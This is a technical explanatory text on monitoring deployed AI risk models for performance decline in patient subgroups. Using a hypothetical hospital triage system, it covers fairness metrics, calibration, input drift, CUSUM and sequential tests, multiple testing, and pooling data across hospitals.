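Figures for each characteristic separately can all look normal while a combination does badly. Suppose the triage system flags these shares of true cases, with 100 cases in each cell:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority language | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Majority language | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Both | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A provider that checked language and gender separately would find no difference, even though the system misses a quarter of cases among minority-language women and among majority-language men.

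Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Two genders, four age bands, five ethnic groups and two disability statuses make 80 groups. The hospital's 500 true cases a month would average about six per group, and the smallest groups would often have none. He and colleagues' secure system can calculate figures for combined groups, but they describe reliable monitoring of very small ones as an unsolved problem. Combinations also make people easier to identify, so a hospital that withholds small totals will withhold more of them.

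### Searching for groups that nobody named

An analyst can also start from the errors and look for what the affected people have in common. One method divides the cases by each recorded fact in turn, keeps the division that best separates high error rates from low ones, and then divides the resulting groups again. Another clusters people with similar records and compares the clusters' error rates. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used a tool that looks for disadvantaged groups without data on ethnic origin or other demographic characteristics. The paper argues that legal uncertainty about how the AI Act and the GDPR interact makes such methods necessary.

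In the triage example, such a search could show the decline more clearly than figures for the whole subgroup. Suppose 100 of the subgroup's 300 true cases a year take the heart medicine, and hardly anyone outside the subgroup does. The system flags 55 of these 100 and 170 of the other 200, so its sensitivity for the subgroup is 75%. A search that divided patients by medication would find a sensitivity of 55% among those taking the medicine, 30 points below the rest, and would point directly to the cause.

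The search would find nothing if the records did not show who takes the medicine. It also depends on accurate outcome labels. If analysts test hundreds of groups, some will look bad by chance. To follow a group over time, analysts must keep the definition they used when they first found it, because a new search each year may define the group differently.

A search of this kind also cannot show whether the system disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin. The auditors of a Dutch student-grant system lacked sensitive data, so they tested for bias against groups that the law does not specifically protect. Van Bekkum says this can give a first impression. The triage hospital would still need to find out whether the patients on the heart medicine mostly speak the minority language. But it would have to ask about only 100 or so cases, which is much easier to defend as strictly necessary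 than collecting the language of every patient.

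## Metrics that show decline in one group

An analyst who knows which patients deteriorated and which group each belongs to still has to choose which metrics to calculate. Some common metrics stay level or improve while a system gets worse for a group, so a provider could review subgroup figures every month and miss the decline.

### One decline in nine measures

In another version of the triage example, the subgroup is people with a chronic illness, and by month 20 nearly all of them take the heart medicine that slows the pulse. Their real risk stays the same, but the slower pulse halves the model's estimated odds of deterioration for each of them. A score of 60%, which means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, therefore falls to 43%, which means odds of 0.75. To give whole numbers, the table combines one month's results from four hospitals of the usual size, which together see 2,000 patients from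 the subgroup.

| Patients | Deteriorated | Score at month 0 | Score at month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 43% |
| 75 | 15 | 20% | 11% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 5.3% |
| 225 | 9 | 4% | 2.0% |
| 1,500 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The threshold is 8%. By month 20 the system no longer flags the 100 patients whose real risk is 10%, so it misses the ten of them who deteriorate. In the formulas below, TP and FN are the flagged and unflagged patients who deteriorated, and FP and TN are the flagged and unflagged patients who did not.

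| Measure | Formula | Month 0 | Month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 85% | 75% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 10% | 5.3% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 31% | 43% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all patients | 89.75% | 93.75% |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Share of case/non-case pairs in which the case has the higher score (ties count half) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
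| Observed-to-expected ratio | Number who deteriorated ÷ sum of scores | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Calibration slope | b in: log-odds of outcome = a + b × log-odds of score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ all patients | 13.75% | 8.75% |
| Override rate | Flags dismissed by staff ÷ all flags | 35% | 29% |

The override rate assumes that nurses dismiss half of the false alarms and none of the correct flags.

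Only sensitivity and the observed-to-expected ratio clearly show the decline. The selection rate falls too, but a provider could attribute that to healthier patients. The other metrics stay the same or seem to improve. Accuracy rises by four points because the system raises 90 fewer false alarms and misses only ten more cases.

Sensitivity does not reveal an increase in false alarms. If the medicine had instead raised scores enough to push more patients over the threshold, sensitivity would have stayed level or risen, while the extra false alarms would have raised the false positive rate and lowered PPV. A false alarm in triage mostly wastes staff time, but in software that looks for benefit fraud it can lead to an investigation of an innocent family, so the false positive rate should probably take priority there.

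Someone could object that 90 fewer false alarms are worth something. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend a measure called net benefit, which weighs the two kinds of error using the threshold t:

net benefit = [TP − FP × t ÷ (1 − t)] ÷ all patients

A threshold of 8% implies that finding one case is worth 11.5 false alarms, so avoiding 90 false alarms makes up for about eight of the ten extra missed cases, and the net loss is only about two cases a month. This seems to measure the harm fairly for the group as a whole, but it leaves out how the system now treats its members compared with other people. A patient in the subgroup needs a real risk of almost 15% to be flagged, compared with 8% for anyone else.

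### Ranking, calibration and selection

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every score from a cancer model by 100 would not change its AUC, although even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. In their real example, a model for ovarian tumours had an AUC of 0.91 among 894 women, but 23% more of them had cancer than its scores predicted.

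AUC is still useful when a change alters the ranking within the subgroup. If only a third of the subgroup took the medicine, those patients would drop below healthier ones who did not take it, and the subgroup's AUC would fall. But an AUC calculated within the subgroup excludes everyone else, so it cannot show that the whole subgroup has moved down the queue.

The observed-to-expected ratio does show this if the analyst calculates it for the subgroup. Across all patients at the four hospitals, it would be only 1.02. Errors can also cancel out in the ratio. Suppose 100 patients score 50% and 40 of them deteriorate, while 1,000 patients score 1% and 20 of them deteriorate. The scores predict 60 cases and there are 60, so the ratio is 1, although twice as many low-scoring patients deteriorate as predicted. The calibration slope would be 0.76. A slope below 1 means that high scores are too high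 and low scores too low. A provider therefore needs both the ratio and the slope, and preferably a plot of predicted against observed risk for each group, which Van Calster and colleagues consider the key tool for assessing calibration.

The provider can calculate the selection rate on the same day because the calculation does not require outcomes. In the triage example, the rate falls by more than a third, which should prompt an investigation. But it would stay the same if the system flagged as many people as before and chose the wrong ones. The selection rate matters more in its own right when the output is an opportunity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

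### How often staff overrule the system

Staff may notice a problem before it appears in the outcome data. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists clusters of clinician overrides among the signals that hospitals should monitor. In the triage example, though, the override rate falls because nurses have fewer false alarms to dismiss. A better signal would be the share of unflagged patients whom nurses move up the queue on their own judgement. The hospital would have to record those decisions, and the signal would still miss patients if nurses, like the model, took a normal pulse as reassuring.

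Override rates also vary for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites reviews in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, and lists workload, repeated exposure and interface design as influences. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study at clinics run by the healthcare company Penda, 35–40% of visits initially ended with a serious alert unresolved. After Penda improved the tool and began to promote its use, the figure fell to 20% among clinicians who had it and stayed at 40% among those who did not. A hospital that looked only at the trend could mistake the effect of better training for an improvement in the model. Comparing the subgroup with other patients seen by the same staff in the same month avoids much of this problem.

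### The level in each group and the gap between groups

Providers can report sensitivity as a level for each group or as a gap, the difference between groups. Neither is enough alone. Suppose the triage provider updates its model after month 20, and the update harms everyone outside the subgroup:

| | Everyone else | Subgroup | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 85% | 85% | 0 points |
| Month 20 | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
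| Month 40 | 76% | 75% | 1 point |

At month 40 the subgroup is no better off, and a single hospital misses about 114 cases a month among its other patients, up from 71. A provider that tracked only the gap between the groups would conclude that it had almost solved the problem.

Comparing each group only with its own past can also hide a gap between groups. If the update had instead raised sensitivity to 93% for everyone else and 86% for the subgroup, both groups would be above their starting level, but a seven-point gap would have opened where there had been none.

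Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to describe a system becoming more equal because the better-served group does worse. They mainly discuss methods that developers use to make models fairer. When they ran the standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, the methods narrowed gaps partly by reducing performance for the advantaged group. In their hypothetical cancer-screening system, the last step towards equality is to relabel some high-risk white patients as low-risk, which does nothing for Black patients. They also criticise the usual practice of reporting fairness as a single difference between two groups' figures, because it conceals such losses.

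The same criticism applies to monitoring over time. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, tracks a fairness gap between groups after deployment. A provider using such a tool should record each group's performance as well as the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates that every group must reach. With a minimum sensitivity of 80%, the triage provider would have had to act on the subgroup at month 20 and on both groups at month 40.

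### Separating worse performance from a different mix of patients

A group's sensitivity can fall even if the system works as well as before for every type of patient, because the group now contains more patients of a type that it never handled well. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, divide a change in average performance into a part due to the mix of inputs and a part due to the relationship between inputs and outcomes. An analyst can split sensitivity in a similar way by using shares of the true cases:

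change = sum of [(new share − old share) × old sensitivity] + sum of [new share × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity)]

Suppose the subgroup's true cases divide by age as follows:

| | Share before | Share after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 75% | 50% | 90% | 85% |
| 80 and over | 25% | 50% | 70% | 65% |
| Whole subgroup | 100% | 100% | 85% | 75% |

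The change in mix accounts for (−0.25 × 90) + (0.25 × 70) = −5 points. The change within age groups accounts for (0.5 × −5) + (0.5 × −5) = −5 points. Together they give the ten-point fall.

The mix can also hide a decline. If a new clinic had taken over all the patients aged 80 and over, the subgroup's sensitivity would still be 85%, even though it had fallen by five points among the patients who remained.

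*What Changed?* (2026) recommends retraining if the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, and reweighting or recalibration if only the inputs have changed. But a provider should not treat a change in the patient mix as an excuse, because the older patients in the example are served just as badly whatever the cause, and there are now more of them.

The result also depends on what the hospital records. An analyst who divides patients only by age would count the effect of the heart medicine as worse performance within each age group. If the hospital also recorded medication, part of the decline might appear as a change in mix, with more patients now taking a medicine that had always caused the model to make errors. The formula also fails for a type of patient who was absent in the earlier period, because there is no earlier sensitivity to use. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under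 Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this by comparing the two periods on a population common to both.

Singh and colleagues also search for affected subgroups automatically. Their method tests for a decline larger than a set tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size, and an expert must choose both numbers in advance. If the expert set the minimum at 10% of patients, the triage subgroup would be too small to be tested.

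Calibration can help tell the two causes apart. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that when a model predicts a future outcome from its causes, a change in the mix of patients alters AUC but leaves a well-calibrated model well calibrated. When a model infers a present disease from its symptoms, the same change alters calibration but not AUC. The triage system mostly predicts the future, so worse calibration in the subgroup would be stronger evidence of a real problem than a lower AUC. Van Amsterdam examined 1,170 validation studies of heart-disease models and found that AUC varied more for models that predict the future, but the empirical support is uneven because only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models.

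### Why the measures cannot all be equal

So far the subgroup has had the same outcome rate as everyone else. If the rates differ, some measures must differ as well, however good the model is. Suppose deteriorations in the subgroup roughly double while the model stays the same. Under label shift, the measures change as they did in the influenza example. Under covariate shift, twice as many patients fall into each of the four higher score bands, and every score remains correct.

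| | Everyone else | Subgroup, label shift | Subgroup, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate | 5% | 10% | 9.6% |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 85% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| PPV | 31% | 49% | 31% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.00 |

Label shift opens an 18-point gap in PPV, and covariate shift opens an 11-point gap in the false positive rate. Nobody has touched the software in either case. Chouldechova gives the equation that connects these measures, where p is a group's outcome rate:

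false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different outcome rates, their false positive rates must differ. With a PPV of 31% and a sensitivity of 85%, the false positive rate is 10% when the outcome rate is 5%, and 21% when the outcome rate is 10%.

Chouldechova wrote during a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The software's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the figures. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and because these rates differed, equally reliable ratings had to produce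 unequal error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal outcome rates or the model predicts perfectly: scores are calibrated in each group, people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not have it. In the covariate-shift example, the scores are calibrated, but patients who stay well have an average score of 6.2% in the subgroup and 3.1% elsewhere. Even approximate versions of the three conditions can hold together only if outcome rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect.

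A provider that sees a new gap should therefore first check whether the outcome rate has changed. It should also decide before launch which measure matters most. Otherwise it could defend itself with whichever measure stayed equal, citing sensitivity after label shift and PPV after covariate shift. Neher and Wolfson (2026) focus on within-group calibration of clinical risk models in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*. For triage, it makes sense to track sensitivity as well, because the main harm is a missed patient.

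Despite the conflict, a gap between groups can indicate a problem with the system. But Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose populations differ. They suggest weighting the data to make the groups comparable, for example by giving both the same age distribution. If the gap then disappears, age explains it; otherwise, the provider has to look for another cause. Weighting cannot correct for people missing from the data, such as patients the system missed who went to a different hospital.

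### Changes in the inputs as an early warning

All the measures that compare outputs with outcomes have to wait for the outcomes. Changes in the inputs are visible at once, and banks have long tracked them with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides an input into categories and compares each category's current share, P, with its share at the start, q:

PSI = sum over categories of (P − q) × ln(P ÷ q)

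*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) reports the usual rule of thumb for the population stability index, under which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. It also suggests a simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each category.

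Suppose the share of subgroup patients with a fast pulse falls from 40% to 15% as more of them take the heart medicine. The subgroup's PSI is 0.33 and the overlap is 75%, so an analyst would have a clear warning before any outcomes arrived. For the hospital as a whole, the share falls only from 40% to 38.75%. The overlap is almost 99% and the PSI is 0.0007, about one five-hundredth of the subgroup's value. Averaging hides a change in the inputs even more than it hides a fall in sensitivity, so analysts also need to calculate input measures by group.

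Input measures, like performance estimates made from scores alone, miss any harmful change that leaves the inputs unchanged. If a new strain of infection made patients with the same age, pulse and symptoms twice as likely to deteriorate, the PSI of every input would be zero. In *What Changed?*, an input-based detector flagged changed inputs within 1,000 records but missed every change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes in two standard test datasets.

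Input-drift metrics such as the population stability index (PSI) also flag harmless changes. Suppose a new bus timetable raises the share of patients who arrive at night from 20% to 45%, and the model gives arrival time no weight. The PSI is 0.30, a "substantial" change, but no patient's score changes. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, created such changes by altering a chest X-ray model's internal representation of the images in six ways that could not affect its outputs. A monitor of the representation raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor of the outputs never did.

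Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a case that is harder to classify, in which a new lender checks everyone's credit history for a marketing campaign and so adds an enquiry to every file. The customers are no riskier than before, but a model that counts enquiries will give some of them worse scores, so a bank would be wrong to dismiss the alarm as harmless.

Newer methods aim to flag only changes in the data that make predictions worse. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that briefly retrains part of a model to contradict its original predictions on new data while staying correct on old cases with known outcomes. If the model can easily be retrained to do both, the new data probably lie outside what it has learned. Across 14 data sets, the method raised fewer false alarms over harmless changes than most alternatives. However, the basic limit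 still applies because the method uses no outcomes from the new data.

Drift measures are also unreliable for small subgroups. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran daily checks for 30 days on data that had not changed, with an alarm at a PSI of 0.2. The index raised a false alarm every day with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than two days on average with 200. The triage subgroup has about 17 patients a day at one hospital, so the provider would need about two weeks of data for a usable figure. Statistical tests of the difference between two samples can instead miss real changes when the samples are small. In Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, such a test found no significant change in samples of 500 X-rays, however far the researchers raised the proportion of men.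 With 4,000 X-rays, it detected an increase of 40%. One triage hospital would take eight months to see that many subgroup patients.

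## Detecting a slow decline over time

A drop in a subgroup's monthly figure may be a real decline or chance. The triage subgroup has 25 true cases a month, so chance alone typically moves its measured sensitivity about seven points from the true value. Even a provider that tracks the right measure for the right group has to wait for more cases to tell which it is, while the system continues to miss patients.

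### How long detection takes

Statisticians usually fix two error rates before they test for a change. A two-sided 5% test has a 5% chance of signalling a change, in either direction, when nothing has changed. A test with 80% power has an 80% chance of signalling a decline of a given size if that decline is real. If the provider knows the baseline sensitivity p₀ and wants to detect a fall to p₁, it needs roughly this many true cases:

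n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

For one hospital in the triage example, this gives:

| Fall in sensitivity | True cases needed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup, 85% to 75% | 114 | 4.6 |
| Subgroup, 85% to 80% | 430 | 17 |
| All patients, 85% to 84.5% | about 40,000 | 81 |

The first and last rows describe the same decline. A provider with subgroup figures could detect it after the system had missed about a dozen more patients than before. A provider with only overall figures would need almost seven years, by which time the system would have missed about 200 more. Halving the size of the decline roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it, so small declines take a long time to confirm.

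The formula gives the number of true cases needed, so detecting a fall still takes a long time in a group with many patients but few deteriorations. It also assumes that the provider knows the baseline exactly. If the provider has to estimate the baseline from the subgroup's early results, it needs about 250 cases from before the fall and 250 from after it, or ten months of each.

The formula also assumes a sudden fall. Suppose sensitivity in the subgroup instead drops by half a percentage point a month. The first months then contain almost no decline, so including them makes the average decline smaller and harder to detect. Even if the provider started counting on the day the decline began, it would need about 19 months to reach 80% power, and by then sensitivity would have fallen to 75.5%. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on models that predict radio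 interference, similarly reports that a detector found abrupt steps within a few hundred samples but took about ten times as long to find a gradual ramp.

Waiting for outcomes adds to these times. In triage the wait is 30 days, so 4.6 months becomes 5.6 months. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how such delays affect a detector that raised an alarm when a model's precision (its positive predictive value) fell by more than 5%. The alarm came several steps late when outcomes were delayed by a week, and never came when they were delayed by a month. The simulation covered only about 33 days, so a detector with month-old outcomes had almost no chance of raising an alarm, but a provider that reviews its figures for a fixed period after launch could have the same problem.

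### Why the baseline should stay fixed

Suppose the provider combines data from so many hospitals that chance hardly affects its monthly figures. It sets an alarm for any fall of two points from one month to the next, and the subgroup loses half a point a month:

| Month | Sensitivity | Change from previous month | Change from month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |
| 4 | 83% | −0.5 points | −2 points |
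| 10 | 80% | −0.5 points | −5 points |
| 20 | 75% | −0.5 points | −10 points |

A month-on-month alarm with a two-point limit never goes off, even though the subgroup's figure falls by ten points over 20 months. With the same limit and month 0 as a fixed reference, the alarm would go off in month 4. At a single hospital, the month-on-month alarm would go off too often to be useful. One extra missed case moves the subgroup's figure by four points, so the alarm would go off in about four months out of ten even if nothing had changed.

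*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), on drift in online retail, describes both a reference window that moves forward with the data and one that stays fixed on data from before the drift. A moving reference avoids flagging slow, harmless changes. *Q-TRACE* (2026) uses one for this reason to detect attacks on quantum communication links, where equipment drifts slowly in normal use. But an attack that builds up over a longer period than the reference window covers can go undetected, so the system also keeps a fixed reference, which eventually catches such attacks.

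The kind of drift a comparison can detect also depends on how much recent data it includes. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), small windows of data are better for detecting sudden drift but may miss gradual changes, while large ones may miss rapid drift. A provider could therefore compare both the latest month and the latest year with the same fixed baseline.

A fixed baseline can also change unintentionally. If a provider tolerates a loss of up to seven points but adopts the latest figure as the new baseline at each yearly review, a loss of six points a year will never trigger action. Replacing the baseline makes sense after retraining the model, but the provider should also keep the original figure to track the total change since launch.

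### Adding up small signs

Testing each month separately wastes information, because several slightly bad months in a row are stronger evidence of decline than any one of them. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control, combines this evidence by adding up each month's deviation from the expected level. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes it as effective for detecting subtle, gradual changes.

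To set up the chart, the provider chooses an acceptable miss rate and an unacceptable one. For the triage subgroup these could be 15% and 25%. Each true case then adds or subtracts a fixed amount, depending on how much more likely its result would be at the unacceptable rate:

miss: ln(0.25 ÷ 0.15) = +0.51

hit: ln(0.75 ÷ 0.85) = −0.125

A miss counts for about four times as much as a hit because misses are rarer. The total can never go below zero. Eight cases might go as follows:

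| Case | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hit | 0 |
| 2 | Miss | 0.51 |
| 3 | Hit | 0.39 |
| 4 | Hit | 0.26 |
| 5 | Miss | 0.77 |
| 6 | Hit | 0.65 |
| 7 | Miss | 1.16 |
| 8 | Miss | 1.67 |

At a miss rate of 15%, the hits outweigh the misses and the total keeps returning to zero. At 25%, it rises by about 0.85 a month on average. The provider raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, and the choice of threshold involves a trade-off. For the subgroup at one hospital, the approximate averages are:

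| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a sudden fall to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2.7 months |
| 4 | 7 years | 3.9 months |
| 5 | 21 years | 5.0 months |

Each step up makes false alarms about three times rarer but delays detection by a little over a month, which means about three more missed patients. The first few steps are worth the delay, although for a system whose errors kill people, an earlier warning may justify a false alarm every two or three years. Prathapan, a fellow at the US Food and Drug Administration, presented a tool called *AIM-CU* that does this calculation for medical AI. The user enters an acceptable false alarm rate, and the tool returns the chart settings and the expected delay.

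The chart works best for the decline it was designed to detect. If sensitivity fell only to 80%, the total would barely rise on average, and a chart with a threshold of 4 would take about ten months to raise an alarm. In the gradual version of the decline, the miss rate takes more than nine months to reach the level at which the total tends to rise. The alarm would typically come about a year after the decline began, when sensitivity was already below 80%.

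An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is an alternative that is easier to explain to hospital managers because it stays in percentage points. Each month the provider calculates:

new average = λ × this month's sensitivity + (1 − λ) × previous average

With λ = 0.2, the latest month gets a fifth of the weight and older months get progressively less. A common rule is to raise an alarm when this average moves more than three of its standard deviations from the baseline, which for the subgroup means falling below about 78%. After a sudden fall to 75%, the average would cross this limit in about six months. During a steady loss of half a point a month, it would lag about two points behind the true figure and cross the limit around month 18. A smaller λ reduces the effect of chance, which allows a tighter limit, but it also lengthens the lag.

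### Checking continuously without constant false alarms

The 114-case calculation assumes that the provider tests once, after the 114th case. In practice, people check dashboards every week and stop when they see something alarming. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that running a 5% test every day for a year will almost certainly produce a false alarm, even if the model is stable.

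*Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in systems where AI models grade the answers of language models. A standard 5% test, repeated at every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of stable data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. Some alarms that seemed to detect a real change were also false, because they came before the change.

Tests that are valid under continuous checking solve this problem by treating the evidence as a bet. The triage provider starts with a notional stake of 1 and bets that the miss rate has risen from 15% to 25%. Each miss multiplies the stake by 1.67 (25% ÷ 15%) and each hit multiplies it by 0.88 (75% ÷ 85%). If the miss rate is still 15%, the bet is fair and the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average:

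0.15 × 1.67 + 0.85 × 0.88 = 1

By Ville's inequality, a fair bet of this kind has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. The provider can therefore check the results as often as it likes and raise an alarm when the bet reaches that level, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the system's lifetime. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies the same idea to a fixed limit on a model's error rate, which would suit a provider that has promised a minimum sensitivity for every group.

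The guarantee makes detection slower if the decline comes late. The CUSUM chart uses the logarithms of the same multipliers, so a stake of 20 corresponds to a CUSUM total of 3. But the CUSUM total can't fall below zero, while the stake can keep shrinking. After two stable years, the stake would typically be down to about one sixty-millionth. If sensitivity then fell to 75%, the stake would need about 25 months to reach 20, compared with under three months for a CUSUM chart with a threshold of 3. The floor at zero makes the CUSUM chart quicker, but it also means the chart will eventually raise a false alarm.

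Farran reduces this problem by spreading the stake over bets that start at every possible time. Later bets get a smaller share, so they have to grow more before they trigger an alarm. If the triage provider used the same weights with one new bet a month, a bet starting in month 25 would have to grow 13,000-fold, which would take about 11 months. The method also ranks each new result against all the earlier ones, so results after a change gradually become part of the reference and the signal fades. Farran warns that a change after a long stable period may therefore not trigger an alarm.

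The method raised false alarms on 3.8% of 10,000 artificial data streams. It took an average of 77 cases to detect an abrupt change and 189 to detect a gradual one. The third test is closest to the subgroup problem because the change began in one part of the data and spread in stages. The delay in that test was 1,919 cases. An older method called ADWIN needed 115 cases in the same test and had fewer false alarms, but it offers no guarantee for monitoring without an end date.

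A monitor can also be slow because it is designed to ignore some changes. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studies models that predict which American borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers repay early, and a simple monitor raises an alarm even if the model still ranks them correctly. Xu's test takes the monthly number of early repayments as given and checks only which borrowers they came from. In simulations, it took a median of 45 months to detect a serious weakening of the model. A CUSUM chart on the scores took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the general level of early repayments had changed.

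Xu's results also show that an ordinary dashboard may reveal little. In the simulations, an AUC chart with the usual industry thresholds raised a false alarm on nearly every stable run. On real loans from 2004 to 2015, about 78% of the month-to-month variation in a regularly retrained model's AUC could arise without any change in how scores related to repayments.

A triage provider should be careful about copying the test, because a change in level can itself be the harm. For example, when the heart medicine halved the estimated odds for everyone in the subgroup, the calibration slope stayed at 1.00, so a monitor of the slope alone would have missed the change. Xu runs a second monitor for the level, which a hospital would need more than the slope monitor.

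### The cost of watching many groups

The provider does not know in advance for which group the system's performance will decline, so it will want to test several. If it runs 20 tests a month at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it will get one false alarm a month on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in any month is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Groups that overlap, such as women and people over 80, make the tests dependent, which changes the 64% but not the average. After a year of investigating false alarms, the provider's staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

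CUSUM charts have the same problem, though it is milder. Twenty charts with a threshold of 4, each tracking a group the size of the triage subgroup, would together produce a false alarm about every four months.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group is then tested at the 0.25% level, and the risk of any false alarm in a given month is at most 5%. But detecting the fall from 85% to 75% now takes 209 cases instead of 114, or 8.3 months instead of 4.6. Adding groups to protect more people therefore makes it slower to detect a decline in any one group.

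The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. It ranks the groups by their p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the second smallest with 0.5% and so on. Suppose two of the 20 groups have p-values of 0.4%. Bonferroni would flag neither, but Benjamini-Hochberg flags both, because the second is below its 0.5% limit and the procedure also flags every group ranked before it. This is useful if one cause, such as a new medicine, affects several groups.

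Neither correction accounts for repeating the tests every month for years. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that this problem has no complete solution. Any method that is bound to raise a false alarm eventually, as CUSUM charts are, has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. If no group has changed and the provider reports at the first alarm, every group in the report is a false discovery, however long the alarm took to come.

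One proposal is to limit the error in proportion to the expected length of monitoring. For example, a limit of 0.1% a month would keep the false discovery rate at or below 5% for a provider that stops and reports within 50 months on average. The method also requires less evidence to flag each group when several show signs of change. Methods that hold the false discovery rate constant instead have to become stricter over time. Slow declines usually come late, and the review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that these stricter methods can take a long time to detect late changes because their threshold has risen in the meantime.

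A provider can largely avoid this problem by deciding before launch which few groups matter most and testing those at the full 5% level. It can then apply a stricter test to the remaining groups, or respond to an alarm in one of them by checking a fresh batch of cases. However, this approach gives the weakest protection to groups nobody thought of.

### Pooling hospitals

A hospital with 1,000 patients a month would need almost four years to detect the ten-point fall in the subgroup, while 20 such hospitals pooling their data would need 2.3 months. Monthly totals of hits and misses are enough for a CUSUM chart, if privacy rules allow the hospitals to release them.

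*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested whether it was feasible to monitor software that reads chest X-rays across sites. It used CUSUM charts adjusted for patients' age and sex to track how often the software reported each finding. These charts can show that the software has started to report fewer cases of pneumonia, but not whether it is missing real cases. The system kept raw data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data after that period, so they could not reanalyse them.

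Pooling works well if the decline happens at every hospital. Suppose instead that doctors prescribe the heart medicine widely at only four of the 20. Sensitivity in the subgroup falls by ten points at those four hospitals but by only two points in the pooled data, so detecting the decline from the pooled data would take 52 months. It would take 46 months with data from one affected hospital and 11 with data from all four, but the provider doesn't know which four to combine. It could group hospitals by factors that could plausibly cause a decline, such as region, record-keeping software or prescribing habits, and run a chart for each group as well as one for all the hospitals.

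### Pooling groups

A hierarchical model shares information between subgroups instead of hospitals. It treats each group's sensitivity as a variation on a common average and pulls extreme results towards that average:

adjusted estimate = w × the group's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much the groups' true rates typically differ, and s is the sampling error of a group's observed rate. Small groups have a large s, so the model gives their own results little weight. The usual reason, given in *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), is that separate estimates for many small groups exaggerate the differences between them. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence that such models can predict more accurately than standard methods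 in clinical trials, where researchers often compare 10 to 30 subgroups.

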